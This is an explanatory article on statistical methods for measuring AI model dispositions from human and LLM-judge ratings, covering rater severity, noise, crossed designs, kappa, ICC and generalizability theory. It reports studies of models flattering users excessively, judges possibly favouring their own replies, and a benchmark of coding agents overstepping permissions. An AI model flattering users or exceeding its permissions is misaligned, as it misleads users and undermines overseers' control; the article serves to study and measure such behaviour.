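# Separating an AI model's dispositions from rater bias and noise

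## What a rating of an AI model contains

People who build, buy or regulate AI models need to know how those models tend to behave, and much of the evidence comes from ratings. A person or another language model reads a model's replies and scores them. The score depends on the model, but also on the rater, the situation the model was in, and luck. Examiners, employers and doctors faced the same problem long before AI models existed, and researchers now apply the resulting methods to AI.

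A *rater* is whoever or whatever scores an AI model's behaviour, and a *judge* is a rater that is a language model. A *scenario* is one situation or prompt in which a rater scores the model's behaviour. A *criterion* is one quality, such as honesty or warmth, that the rater scores in a scenario.

### Dispositions and the scenarios behind them

A *disposition* is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way across a stated range of scenarios. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses "propensity" for much the same thing and distinguishes it from a capability. More capability makes a model more likely to succeed at a task, but a model can fail by having too much or too little of a propensity. For example, a tutor who never praises students is not much better than one who praises them too much.

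*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for human and AI raters, defines sycophancy as the tendency to agree too much with users and to flatter them. When a few hundred people report on whether an assistant flatters its users, the correct answer can depend on the topics they discussed with it. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much praise a reply contained and subtracted the amount that the user's contribution deserved, given what one would expect of that user. Praise for adding 5 and 5, for example, suits a child but not a mathematics professor. By this measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of its replies on moral reasoning, 1.3% on economics and 0.3% on chemistry.

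A user who asks only about chemistry and a user who asks only about moral dilemmas could therefore give opposite reports and both be right. The overall rate is useful only alongside the mix of scenarios behind it. For this model, the rate would be about 21% with equal numbers of moral and chemistry questions, 4.5% with nine chemistry questions to every moral one, and almost 38% with nine moral questions to every chemistry one. Small changes in wording also affect the rate. When Vennemeyer and colleagues added "What do you think?" to the user's message, the rate of excessive praise from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 7.1% to 15.2%.

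Models still have dispositions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions in 30 different tasks, many of them after a chat with an AI model, and the model was more flattering than critical in all 30. *EigenBench* (2025) tested five models with each of five personas, which are instructions to behave as, say, a utilitarian or a corporate assistant. The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in the resulting scores and the underlying model for 21%. The model's share would presumably have been larger with milder personas, so it also depends on the scenarios tested. A claim that an assistant flatters is incomplete unless it specifies in which situations and with which users.

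### The parts of a score

Suppose that raters score replies from 1 (fawning) to 10 (no flattery at all), so that a higher score is better. A user shows Model A a weak poem and asks for an opinion. The model finds much to admire in it. A rater called Ruth reads the exchange and gives it a 3. One can write her score as a sum:

score = grand mean + model effect + rater effect + scenario effect + interactions + noise

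The values below are invented, but they show what each part stands for.

| Part of the score | Value | Meaning in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Grand mean | 6.0 | The average over all models, raters and scenarios |
| Model effect | −0.5 | Model A flatters somewhat more than the average model |
| Rater effect | −1.0 | Ruth is severe: she scores everything lower than other raters do |
| Scenario effect | −1.5 | Weak poems draw flattery out of most models |
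| Model-by-rater interaction | +0.5 | Ruth likes Model A's style and goes easier on it than on other models |
| Model-by-scenario interaction | −1.0 | Model A flatters about creative work in particular |
| Rater-by-scenario interaction | −0.5 | Ruth edits poetry and is harder than usual on gush about poems |
| Noise | +1.0 | Model A happened to produce one of its milder replies, and Ruth was in a good mood |
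| **Score** | **3.0** | |

A low rater effect is called *severity*, and it applies equally to every model. An interaction is the effect of a combination beyond the separate effects of its parts. If Ruth scores one model higher than her severity and that model's average would predict, the difference is a model-by-rater interaction.

Which parts of a rating count as error depends on the question. Model A's average rating across all the scenarios should be the grand mean plus the model effect, 5.5, so Ruth's 3 is far too low as a measure of its general behavior. Its expected rating with weak poems also includes the scenario effect and the model-by-scenario interaction, which bring it down to 3.0. Ruth's score matches that number only because her severity, her liking for the model, her views on poetry and the noise happened to cancel, and nobody could tell that from her score alone. Estimating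 the size of each part requires many ratings in which models, raters and scenarios vary separately.

Real judges show the same pattern. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and judge all the answers on a ten-point scale. Gemini 3 Flash was more lenient than GPT-5.2, scoring the replies of Gemini, Claude and Llama 1.68, 1.71 and 1.68 points higher. The gap is nearly constant across these three models, as a difference in severity would produce. But it shrank to 1.04 for GPT-5.2's own replies and to 1.07 for those of Qwen, the weakest of the five, so there was model-by-rater interaction too. GPT-5.2 may have favoured its own replies, but that would not explain the smaller gap for Qwen.

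Zhu and colleagues write their equation for one model at a time, with a separate term for variation between the model's replies to the same prompt. The equation combines interactions that involve the judge with the noise. Some combining is unavoidable when each rater scores each reply only once, because a quirk in how one rater scores one model on one poem then can't be distinguished from chance.

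### Bias, noise and what averaging can do

*Rater bias* is error that a rater repeats, while *noise* is error that changes unpredictably when the same rating is repeated. If Ruth scored a new set of Model A's replies next week, she would still be severe but might not be in a good mood.

Bias can be mistaken for a disposition because it repeats. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 56 language models, with each model rating itself. Such questionnaires include opposing items, like "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". A worrier should agree with the first and disagree with the second. Answering 4 out of 5 to both shows a habit of picking high numbers and gives no information about worry. Meyer and colleagues used the difference between the two kinds of answer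 to estimate the trait and their sum to estimate the habit. The habit accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. A judge of flattery can be checked the same way, by asking separately whether a reply flatters the user and whether it is candid, and seeing whether the judge answers yes to both.

Averaging removes some errors and leaves others. The error in an average of many raters' scores has three parts:

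error of the average = bias that all raters share + average of their separate biases + average noise

The raters' separate biases and noise raise some scores and lower others, so both average out towards zero as more raters are added. If the raters are drawn at random and err independently, the typical size of these errors in the average score is that of a single rater divided by the square root of the number of raters. For example, if one rater's own bias and noise together typically move a score by 2 points, the average of 100 raters is typically off by 2 divided by 10, or 0.2 points, from these sources.

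Now suppose that all of them also mistake smooth flattery for warmth and score such replies 1 point too high. The average will still be about 1 point too high, whether there are 100 raters or 10,000. If a shared bias affects all models equally, it shifts the grand mean and leaves the ranking unchanged. If it favours the models that flatter most smoothly, it raises their model effects, where it is indistinguishable from good behaviour. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method. They measure each judge against the panel average, so a bias common to the panel becomes part of the model's score.

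Having Ruth alone score a thousand more scenarios would reduce the noise but leave the bias from her severity unchanged. Reducing that bias requires more raters or a correction for the current ones.

### How the worse model can win

Separate biases do damage even in an average when different raters score different models. Suppose that Model A deserves a 6 for avoiding flattery and Model B a 5. There are four raters and no noise at all. Paul and Quentin are lenient and add 2 points to everything. Ruth and Sofia are severe and take 2 points off. Each model gets three ratings:

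| Rater | Model A (deserves 6) | Model B (deserves 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Paul (+2) | did not rate | 7 |
| Quentin (+2) | 8 | 7 |
| Ruth (−2) | 4 | 3 |
| Sofia (−2) | 4 | did not rate |
| **Average** | **5.33** | **5.67** |

Model B gets the higher average rating, although the two people who rated both models preferred Model A. The reversal comes entirely from Paul's and Sofia's ratings. Collecting more ratings in the same proportions would produce the same wrong order and make it look more precise. In a *crossed design*, where every rater scores every model in the same scenarios, each rater's severity affects both averages equally, and Model A wins by the full point. Public ratings seldom follow this design because people rate the assistant they happen to use.

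Relying on a single rater is risky even in a crossed design. All five judges in the MT-Bench experiment scored all five models, yet three different models came first, depending on the judge. This disagreement can come from interactions between judges and models, or from noise where the models are close, but not from a judge's severity, which shifts every model's score by the same amount.

### Latent variables and log-odds

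People can't observe a model's disposition directly, so they infer it from replies and ratings. Statisticians call a quantity that must be inferred from data a *latent variable*. The true answer to "did this reply flatter the user?" is also latent if the only evidence is raters' opinions.

Many raters give only a yes or a no, and then the sum above runs into trouble. Percentages stop at 0 and 100. If a model flatters in 95% of scenarios and some rater reports flattery 10 points more often than average, simple addition predicts 105%. The usual remedy is to add effects on the scale of *log-odds*, also called *logits*. The odds of an event are its probability *p* divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

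logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A probability of 50% is 0 logits, 73% is about 1, 88% is about 2, and 27% is about −1. A logit can be any number, so any sum of effects converts back into a probability through the logistic function *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* is the number of logits. The same shift in logits changes a percentage more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. For example, a rater who is 1 logit more reluctant than average to report flattery reports it in 27% of cases where the average rater reports it in 50%, but in 1.9% where the average rater reports it in 5%.

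Differences between rare behaviours also look larger in logits. Claude's rate of excessive praise is 1.3% in economics and 0.3% in chemistry. These rates are only one percentage point apart, but they differ by about 1.5 logits because the odds in economics are more than four times those in chemistry. A rate of 0.3% may be based on a handful of replies, so whether such a gap deserves attention depends on the number of cases.

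Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use this scale for ratings of hate speech. They put a comment's hatefulness, a question's difficulty and a rater's severity on the same logit scale, so that these values can be subtracted from one another.

### Where the methods came from

The oldest work on this problem comes from educational testing. In the late nineteenth century Edgeworth, in *Problems in Probabilities*, treated the marks that different examiners give the same piece of work as varying according to a law of error, as an astronomer's readings do. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, credit him with what may be the first discussion of measurement error in test scores. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how to correct a correlation for such error. Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, places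 this step at the start of modern test theory.

Much of the evidence on rater bias comes from workplace appraisal. Thorndike (1920) noticed that employers' ratings of a worker's intelligence, industry and technical skill were more closely correlated than he thought plausible, and blamed a "halo" from the rater's general opinion of the person. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, analysed two data sets in which more than 4,000 managers were rated by their bosses, peers, subordinates and themselves. Raters' idiosyncrasies accounted for 62% of the variation in one data set and 53% in the other, while the managers' performance accounted for 21% and 25%.

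Some researchers dispute that all of the rater's share is error. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues point out that one supervisor may see an employee with clients while another sees the same employee running logistics, so their disagreement is partly information. The objection has some force for AI models, because users who rate their own conversations differ in what they ask as well as in how they score. The chemist and the moral philosopher from the flattery example would look like a lenient rater and a severe one.

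The standard method for yes-or-no and other categorical reports came from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered errors in patient records and showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patient's true response. Machine-learning researchers later used the model to combine labels from crowds of paid workers. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, call it a workhorse of that field but note that its assumption of independent errors is debatable.

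### Five questions, in order

Inferring a model's disposition from ratings requires answering five questions. Their order matters because a bad answer to an early question can undermine the later answers.

1. Did whoever collected the ratings do it well? If Paul had rated only Model B and Sofia only Model A, and nobody else had rated either, no calculation could have told a lenient rater from a good model.
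2. Do the raters agree? If they hardly do, they may have different things in mind when they report flattery.
3. How much of the variation in scores comes from the model, as against the raters, the scenarios and chance?
4. Who rated, and would other people, or other judges, have given a different answer?
5. What error do all the raters have in common? Agreement cannot settle this, since raters who are all wrong in the same way agree as well as raters who are right.

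## Collecting ratings and measuring how far raters agree

A rating plan sets which rater scores which model in which scenarios, and no later calculation can recover a comparison that the plan left out. The plan also affects what agreement means. Two raters may agree because both read a reply carefully, because one saw the other's answer, or because nearly all the replies were harmless and anyone would have passed them.

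### Crossed, nested and overlapping designs

In a crossed design a severe rater pulls all the models down equally. In a *nested* design each rater scores only one model. Suppose that Ruth scores only Model A and Paul only Model B, again from 1 (fawning) to 10 (no flattery). Ruth's scores average 4 and Paul's average 7. Each row of this table fits those averages perfectly:

| Explanation | Model A deserves | Ruth adds | Model B deserves | Paul adds |
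|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B is better | 4 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| The models are equal | 5.5 | −1.5 | 5.5 | +1.5 |
| Model A is better | 6 | −2 | 5 | +2 |

A thousand more ratings of the same kind would make the two averages more precise but would not help determine which row is correct. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data of the given kind would determine it uniquely, so the difference between the models is not identifiable here.

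If Paul also scores some of the Model A replies that Ruth has scored, and his average is 8 where hers is 4, he is 4 points more lenient. His 7 for Model B is then a 3 on Ruth's scale, which puts Model A ahead by one point. Only the last row of the table is consistent with these scores.

This is a *partly overlapping* design, and the shared replies *link* the two raters. The link can also be indirect. If Ruth and Quentin both rate some replies, and Quentin and Paul both rate others, then we can compare Ruth's severity with Paul's even though they rated no reply in common.

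A few shared replies make the comparison possible but imprecise. If noise typically moves a single score by 1.5 points, an estimate of the gap between Ruth and Paul from five shared replies has a typical error of about 0.95 points, almost as large as the difference between the models. Fifty shared replies reduce that error to 0.3 points. The correction also assumes that Paul is as lenient with Model B as with Model A, which the analyst can check by having both raters score replies from both models.

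Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, analyzed ratings from an OpenAI project in which 15 raters scored summaries of 639 news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them language models. The raters' work overlapped only partly. Many summaries had only one rater, but some had two, and most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they took on. This was enough to estimate raters' severity within each source's summaries, but not to identify a single model that included source as a further term. The researchers recommend three to five raters per output but warn that the number alone is not enough, because two groups of raters who never score the same material remain unlinked, however large the groups are.

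Public ratings usually have no links between raters, since each user rates one assistant in conversations that nobody else sees. A collector who gets permission to share some transcripts can create links by asking users to score one another's conversations.

### Random assignment, blinding and independence

Where a crossed design is too expensive, the next best option is to assign each rater to a model at random. Lenient raters are then equally likely to get either model, and with many raters the differences in severity average out. With only Ruth and Paul, random assignment would not help, because each model would still be rated by only one of them.

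Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, tested whether gender changes how likeable people find a fictional employee. They randomly assigned 97 people to one version of six profiles and 101 people to the same profiles with the genders swapped. Because nobody saw both versions, raters could not notice the swap and adjust their answers, but this design also made the comparison less precise. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations and could easily have missed a smaller one.

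Raters should not know which model wrote a reply. Someone who has heard that a company's assistant flatters people may find flattery in whatever it writes, and if all the raters have heard the same thing, averaging their scores will not remove the error. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which three experts with psychiatric training scored replies in 1,000 conversations about mental health. Each conversation had one reply from a human and nine from language models, and the experts did not know which was which. The study did not test whether names would have changed the scores, but hiding them takes so little effort that it is worth doing anyway. It does not hide a model's style, which a regular user or a judge model from the same company might recognise. Badawi and colleagues also used four language models as judges, and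 left out each judge's scores for its own replies.

Raters should not see one another's reports. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured what share of published papers say whether the researchers ran their evaluation more than once. Two language models read the papers, and one put the share at 15% and the other at 29%. A person then read 30 of the papers without seeing either model's answers or the passages it had quoted. This person agreed with the first model on 29 of the 30, so Anand concluded that the second model was inaccurate. If the person had seen the first model's answers, they might have agreed out of deference.

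Judges also need a trial run. Before its main experiment, *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) gave every judge 30 invented items, half of them clearly good and half clearly bad. A judge that fails such a test may have misread the scale. A judge can also drop out of a panel unnoticed because it returns no answer. In Anand's study, this happened when judges that reason at length before answering used up their word allowance.

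### Repeat ratings and the caching fault

Asking a rater to score the same reply again shows how much of the score is noise. It also separates that noise from a consistent quirk in how the rater scores one model in one scenario. If the rater instead scores a new reply to the same prompt, the score can also change because the model's replies vary. A good plan includes both. Raters may remember their first score, so repeats should come later and be mixed with other material.

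Judges keep no memory between requests, but the software around them may store earlier responses. Anand requested three ratings of each reply from each judge through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to the companies' models. The gateway cached each response, returning a stored copy when it received the same request again. At first, 99.8% of the repeat ratings were byte-for-byte identical to the originals. The judges looked perfectly consistent, with an estimated noise of zero, because almost all the repeat ratings were copies.

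Anand found the fault because the records included a response identifier, which should be different for each response. Without it, the judges would have seemed consistent. Anyone measuring a judge's consistency should therefore turn caching off and check that the identifiers differ.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, did turn it off when they tested judges for consistency. They ran the judges at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words. Earlier tests they cite found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at that setting, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. So matching verdicts can be genuine, and a consistency figure applies only to the setting that produced it.

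### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is *percent agreement*, the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. Its weakness is that raters can agree by luck, and they do so often when one answer is much more common than the other. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if raters kept their totals of yeses and noes but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

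The correction matters most for rare behaviours, which are often the ones that people worry about. Suppose that two raters read 100 transcripts and report whether the model deceived the user:

| | Second rater: yes | Second rater: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First rater: yes** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **First rater: no** | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| **Total** | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 92 of 100 transcripts, so *p*ₒ is 0.92. Each says yes 6% of the time, so by chance both would say yes in 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of cases and both would say no in 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36%. Adding these gives a *p*ₑ of 0.8872, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29.

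Both figures are correct. The raters gave the same answer on 92% of transcripts, and in nearly all of those both said no. The 0.29 means that their agreement was 29% of the way from the level expected by chance to perfect agreement. When one rater said yes, the other said yes only 2 times in 6, which is perhaps the most useful figure for someone who has to act on a report of deception.

Kappa here depends on very few cases. If one disagreement in each direction had been a shared yes instead, the table would have 4 shared yeses and 6 disagreements, and kappa would be 0.54. Adding transcripts that probably contain the behaviour can give a steadier figure, but it will describe the enriched collection rather than ordinary use.

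### Whether kappa is too harsh on rare behaviours

Many researchers distrust kappa when one answer dominates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it for this reason and reports percent agreement alongside two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. For yes-or-no answers, PABAK is twice the proportion of agreement minus 1. AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that is small when one answer is rare. In the deception example, PABAK is 0.84 and AC1 is 0.91, so agreement in the same table can look poor or excellent depending on the statistic.

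If the second rater is replaced by someone who says no to everything, agreement with the first rater rises to 94%, PABAK to 0.88 and AC1 to 0.94, while kappa falls to 0. Three of the four measures are thus higher for a rater who never reports deception, so they shouldn't be relied on when the rare answer is the one that matters. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* used test sets built so that most items should get the same answer, and checked whether people confirmed it. Those three measures are better suited to that purpose.

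The critics are right that a low kappa need not mean careless raters. Suppose that 3% of transcripts contain deception, and that two raters each independently catch 80% of the real cases and wrongly flag 4% of the others. They will agree about 92% of the time with a kappa of 0.29, much as in the example. If the same raters judge a collection in which half the transcripts contain deception, agreement drops to 80% while kappa rises to 0.59. The raters are equally skilled in both cases, but 38% of each rater's flags are correct in the first collection and 95% in the second. Kappa describes how well the raters' answers work on a particular collection, so it is a mistake to compare kappas across collections with different rates of deception.

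Researchers can also be too quick to blame a low kappa on the rarity of one answer. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two people checked 100 altered texts. One said the intended feature had changed in all 100, and the other said so for 98. Agreement was 98% and kappa was 0.00, as it must be when one rater never varies. On whether there were unintended changes, they agreed for 75% of the texts, and kappa was −0.04. The paper attributes both kappas to extreme rates. But one person reported unintended changes in 19 texts and the other in 8, and 75% agreement means that they both flagged only one of the same texts, so they were apparently looking for different things.

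*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their permissions, raises the same difficulty. Several judges had kappas near or below zero when compared with people on the rarest violations. The researchers read the judges' reasoning and concluded that rarity mostly explained the low kappas. A judge that missed the few real violations would also have a low kappa, so readers need to see the counts. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement alongside the corrected measures. This helps, but the full two-by-two table is better and takes up little more space.

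The opposite error is to quote only percent agreement. Norman and colleagues found that judges that matched people's preferences about 85% of the time on MT-Bench had kappas of only about 0.48. Chance explains only part of that gap, since 85% agreement with two equally common answers gives a kappa of 0.70. The percentage also leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, so the two numbers describe different sets of cases.

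### Measures for scores and for several raters

Kappa treats every disagreement alike. On a ten-point scale, though, a 7 against an 8 is a much smaller matter than a 2 against a 9. *Weighted kappa* gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with its size, usually the square of the difference, so that being 3 points apart counts nine times as much as being 1 point apart:

weighted κ = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)

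*Krippendorff's alpha* has the same form as kappa, but it works with any number of raters and lets the user choose how heavily to penalize each kind of disagreement. It also allows missing ratings, which makes it the natural choice when raters score only partly overlapping sets of items. It estimates chance agreement from all the raters' pooled answers. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for the German public sector, notes that by convention an alpha above 0.67 is acceptable and one above 0.80 is good. These thresholds are rules of thumb, and alpha, like kappa, is sensitive to rare answers.

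The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is for numerical scores. It estimates reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things rated. It comes in two main versions:

ICC for consistency = *V*(things rated) / (*V*(things rated) + *V*(residual))

ICC for absolute agreement = *V*(things rated) / (*V*(things rated) + *V*(raters) + *V*(residual))

*V* stands for variance, and the residual contains the interactions and the noise. The two ICCs differ only in whether they count severity as error. Suppose Ruth gives three models 2, 3 and 4 while Paul gives them 6, 7 and 8. They agree about which model is better and by how much, so the ICC for consistency is 1, but the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.11 because Paul rates every model 4 points higher.

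Reporting only "ICC = 0.8" is therefore ambiguous, because the ICC has several forms. *Intraclass correlations* (1979), a classic guide, distinguishes six. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten and ask researchers to state which one they used.

| Ratings | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Yes or no, or unordered categories, from two raters | Cohen's kappa, with percent agreement and the table of counts |
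| Ordered scores from two raters | Weighted kappa |
| Any of these from several raters, or with gaps | Krippendorff's alpha, with a penalty that suits the scale |
| Numerical scores from several raters | ICC, for consistency or for absolute agreement |
| Rankings | Spearman's correlation for two raters, Kendall's *W* for more |

Reporting more agreement measures often adds no information. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that five popular statistics (the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation) are always equal for yes-or-no answers, so reporting several of them provides no independent confirmation. Kappa differs from that shared value, and the gap grows as the two raters' rates of saying yes move apart. None of these measures shows which rater says yes more often, so the reader still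 needs the table of counts.

Researchers seldom mention two decisions that can change the result more than the choice of statistic. The first is how to treat "cannot tell" answers. In Rao and Callison-Burch's example of 100 items, dropping the undecided items gives a kappa of 0.42 on the remaining 70, counting "cannot tell" as no gives 0.39, and keeping it as a third answer gives 0.37. The second is how to combine criteria. In another of their examples, raters agree well on a common, easy criterion (kappa 0.9) and badly on a rare, hard one (0.2). Averaging the two kappas gives 0.55, but pooling all the answers gives about 0.85 because the easy criterion dominates. If honesty is the hard criterion and politeness the easy one, the pooled figure hides the poor agreement on honesty.

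### The reliability of an average

People seldom use one rater's scores alone, and an average is more reliable than its parts. If the reliability of a single rater is *R*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters:

*R*ₖ = *kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*)

If a single rater's reliability is 0.3, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.68 for the average of five raters, 0.81 for ten and 0.90 for twenty, so each doubling helps less than the last. In the study of fictional employees, Mahmud and colleagues found an ICC of 0.557 for one person and 0.992 for the average of 97 people, which matches the formula's result.

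The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. If all 97 raters shared an error, it would count as a real difference between the profiles, and the reliability would still be 0.992. The figure also applies only to the study's six profiles, which the researchers wrote to range from very likeable to very unlikeable. Raters would have found six similar people harder to tell apart. In studies that rate scenarios or models, the number of raters and scenarios to use depends on how much variation each source contributes.

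### Agreement on order and agreement on level

Raters can agree on which of two models is better while disagreeing on how good either one is. Mahmud and colleagues found this in another part of their study, where 34 language models each rated the likeability of 12 fictional students three times on a scale from 1 to 7. The repeat ratings were very stable, with an average ICC of 0.965. The models also put the students in nearly the same order, with a Kendall's *W* of 0.948, where 1 means all rankings are identical.

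Their average scores nevertheless ranged from 3.87 for the most severe model to 5.09 for the most lenient. That 1.22-point gap is nearly as large as the 1.46-point gap between the students written to be attractive and those written to be mixed. If the most lenient model had rated the mixed students and the most severe had rated the attractive ones, the two groups would have received similar scores. Repeating the ratings did not reveal these differences in severity, because a severe rater remains severe when it rates again.

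The models also differed in how much of the scale they used. The standard deviations of their scores ranged from 1.10 to 2.41, so subtracting each model's average would not have made the scores match. Models and people differed in this way too. Average scores from people and from 14 of the language models had a correlation of 0.98 across the six employee profiles, but the models scored the attractive profiles 0.49 points higher than people did and the unattractive ones 0.49 points lower, differences that cancel in an overall average.

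Which kind of agreement matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing between two assistants needs raters to agree only on order, provided the same raters scored both in the same scenarios, because each rater's severity cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. A regulator who requires a score of at least 7 needs raters to agree on level too. Badawi and colleagues report both kinds of agreement between OpenAI's GPT-4o and human experts. For empathy, the ICC was 0.835 for consistency but only 0.288 for absolute agreement. GPT-4o gave the replies an average score of 4.78 out of 5, while the experts gave them 3.96. The estimate of agreement on order is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.89, because it comes from only nine models.

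Raters can disagree because they use different parts of the scale or because they rank the answers differently. If they only used different parts of the scale, Krippendorff's alpha would be low but Spearman's correlation, which uses only the ranks, would be high. *MÖVE* compared the two measures for three judges on 200 samples and found them almost equal. The judges disagreed about which answers were better, which adjusting for severity cannot correct.

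### Agreement is not correctness

A judge that always prefers whichever reply comes first will agree with itself perfectly, so repeating a question with the replies in the same order can't reveal this bias. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both had a repeat reliability above 0.95. But when the researchers showed them each pair of replies in both orders, the share of wins for the first position was 19 and 13 percentage points, respectively, away from the 50% expected of a judge with no position bias.

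Agreement between different judges is better evidence than a judge's agreement with itself, but neither guarantees that the ratings are correct. *Agreement Without Alignment* found that five judges agreed more with one another after getting clearer instructions, but not more with people. Anand found something similar with summaries that experts had also scored. Going from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and fifty articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, while the rank correlation with the experts' verdicts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. People can also be wrong, so a gap between judges and people does not settle who is mistaken.

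Training raters together can also raise agreement without making the ratings more accurate. If the instructions say that warm praise is never flattery, all the raters will pass the same fawning replies and kappa will go up. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that where the true answers are known, researchers should compare each judge with those answers instead of using agreement. For a disposition such as flattery, the true answers are usually unknown, and agreement is then a minimum requirement because raters who contradict one another cannot all be right.

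### Disagreement about a consistent model

Raters can disagree even when the model is consistent, though people sometimes take low agreement as a sign that the model is erratic. Suppose an assistant gives exactly the same reply to a weak poem fifty times: "There's real feeling here, though the third line limps." Ruth calls it flattery every time and Paul never does. The model and both raters are completely consistent, but the raters agree on 0% of the replies because they disagree about what counts as flattery. Conversely, an assistant that flatters in half of its replies and is blunt in the rest could produce perfect agreement, because each reply is easy to classify.

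Low agreement can result from the choice of categories. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, an automatic classifier sorted moral verdicts into five classes and agreed only modestly with people, with kappas of 0.35 to 0.45. When the researchers reduced the classes to two, the kappas for the same verdicts were 0.79 to 0.90, so most of the disagreement had been about fine distinctions.

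Agreement also looks low when the things rated are alike. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models in several languages, warns that when scores fall in a narrow band, agreement mostly reflects how narrow the band is. This may explain why the judges in Badawi and colleagues' study did worst on safety, with ICCs for consistency between 0.26 and 0.69, compared with 0.85 to 0.95 for guidance (practical advice). The experts' average safety scores for the nine models ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96 out of 5, while their guidance scores ranged from 3.07 to 4.51. When models differ this little, small errors can change their ranking. The ICC therefore can't show whether the judges are bad at assessing safety or the models were about equally safe in these conversations.

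Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish faced the same ambiguity with their summaries. For factual accuracy, pairs of raters gave identical scores on a seven-point scale 68.5% of the time, but weighted kappa was only 0.50. For coherence, it was 0.31. They attribute the low kappas to the many scores of 7, which may mean that the summaries were that good or that the raters couldn't tell the levels apart. Including a few deliberately bad summaries would have helped to decide between these explanations.

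Measuring a model's consistency requires several replies to each prompt and at least two raters for each reply. If the raters agree on each reply but the scores change from one reply to the next, the model is inconsistent. If the raters' scores differ in the same way on every reply, the disagreement comes from the raters.

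## How much of the score comes from the model

An intraclass correlation combines interactions and noise in a single residual, so someone collecting ratings can't use it to decide whether to pay for more raters or more scenarios. *Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, separates interactions from noise. The analyst estimates how much each part of the score varies, then predicts how reliable an average would be with different numbers of raters and scenarios.

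### Estimating the variances

The estimates are simplest to make from a crossed design. Suppose that Ruth and Paul score three models in the same large set of scenarios, again from 1 (fawning) to 10 (no flattery). These are their average scores:

| | Ruth | Paul | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Model B | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Model C | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Average** | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Ruth's average is 1 point below the overall average of 6, and Paul's is 1 point above it. If they differed only in severity, Ruth would give Model B a 5 and Paul would give it a 7. They gave it 4 and 8, so their scores differ from the predictions by −1 and +1. For Model C the differences are +1 and −1, and for Model A both are 0. The squared differences add up to 4. Only two of the six differences can vary freely once the averages are fixed, so the analyst divides by 2 and gets a model-by-rater variance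 of 2.

The three models' averages have a variance of 4, which overstates how much the models differ because the raters' quirks also push the averages apart. The model-by-rater variance is 2, and averaging over two raters halves it to 1, so the model variance is 4 − 1, or 3. The raters' averages have a variance of 2. Each is an average over three models, so the same correction subtracts 2/3 and leaves a rater variance of 1.33.

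Real estimates need more raters, since the rater variance here comes from a single difference between two people. Including scenarios as a third factor adds terms, but the analyst still subtracts one variance from another, and the result can be negative when the true value is close to zero. When Zhu and colleagues estimated how much scores varied across a model's replies to the same prompt, they got negative values for Gemini and Claude and set both to zero, which is the usual convention.

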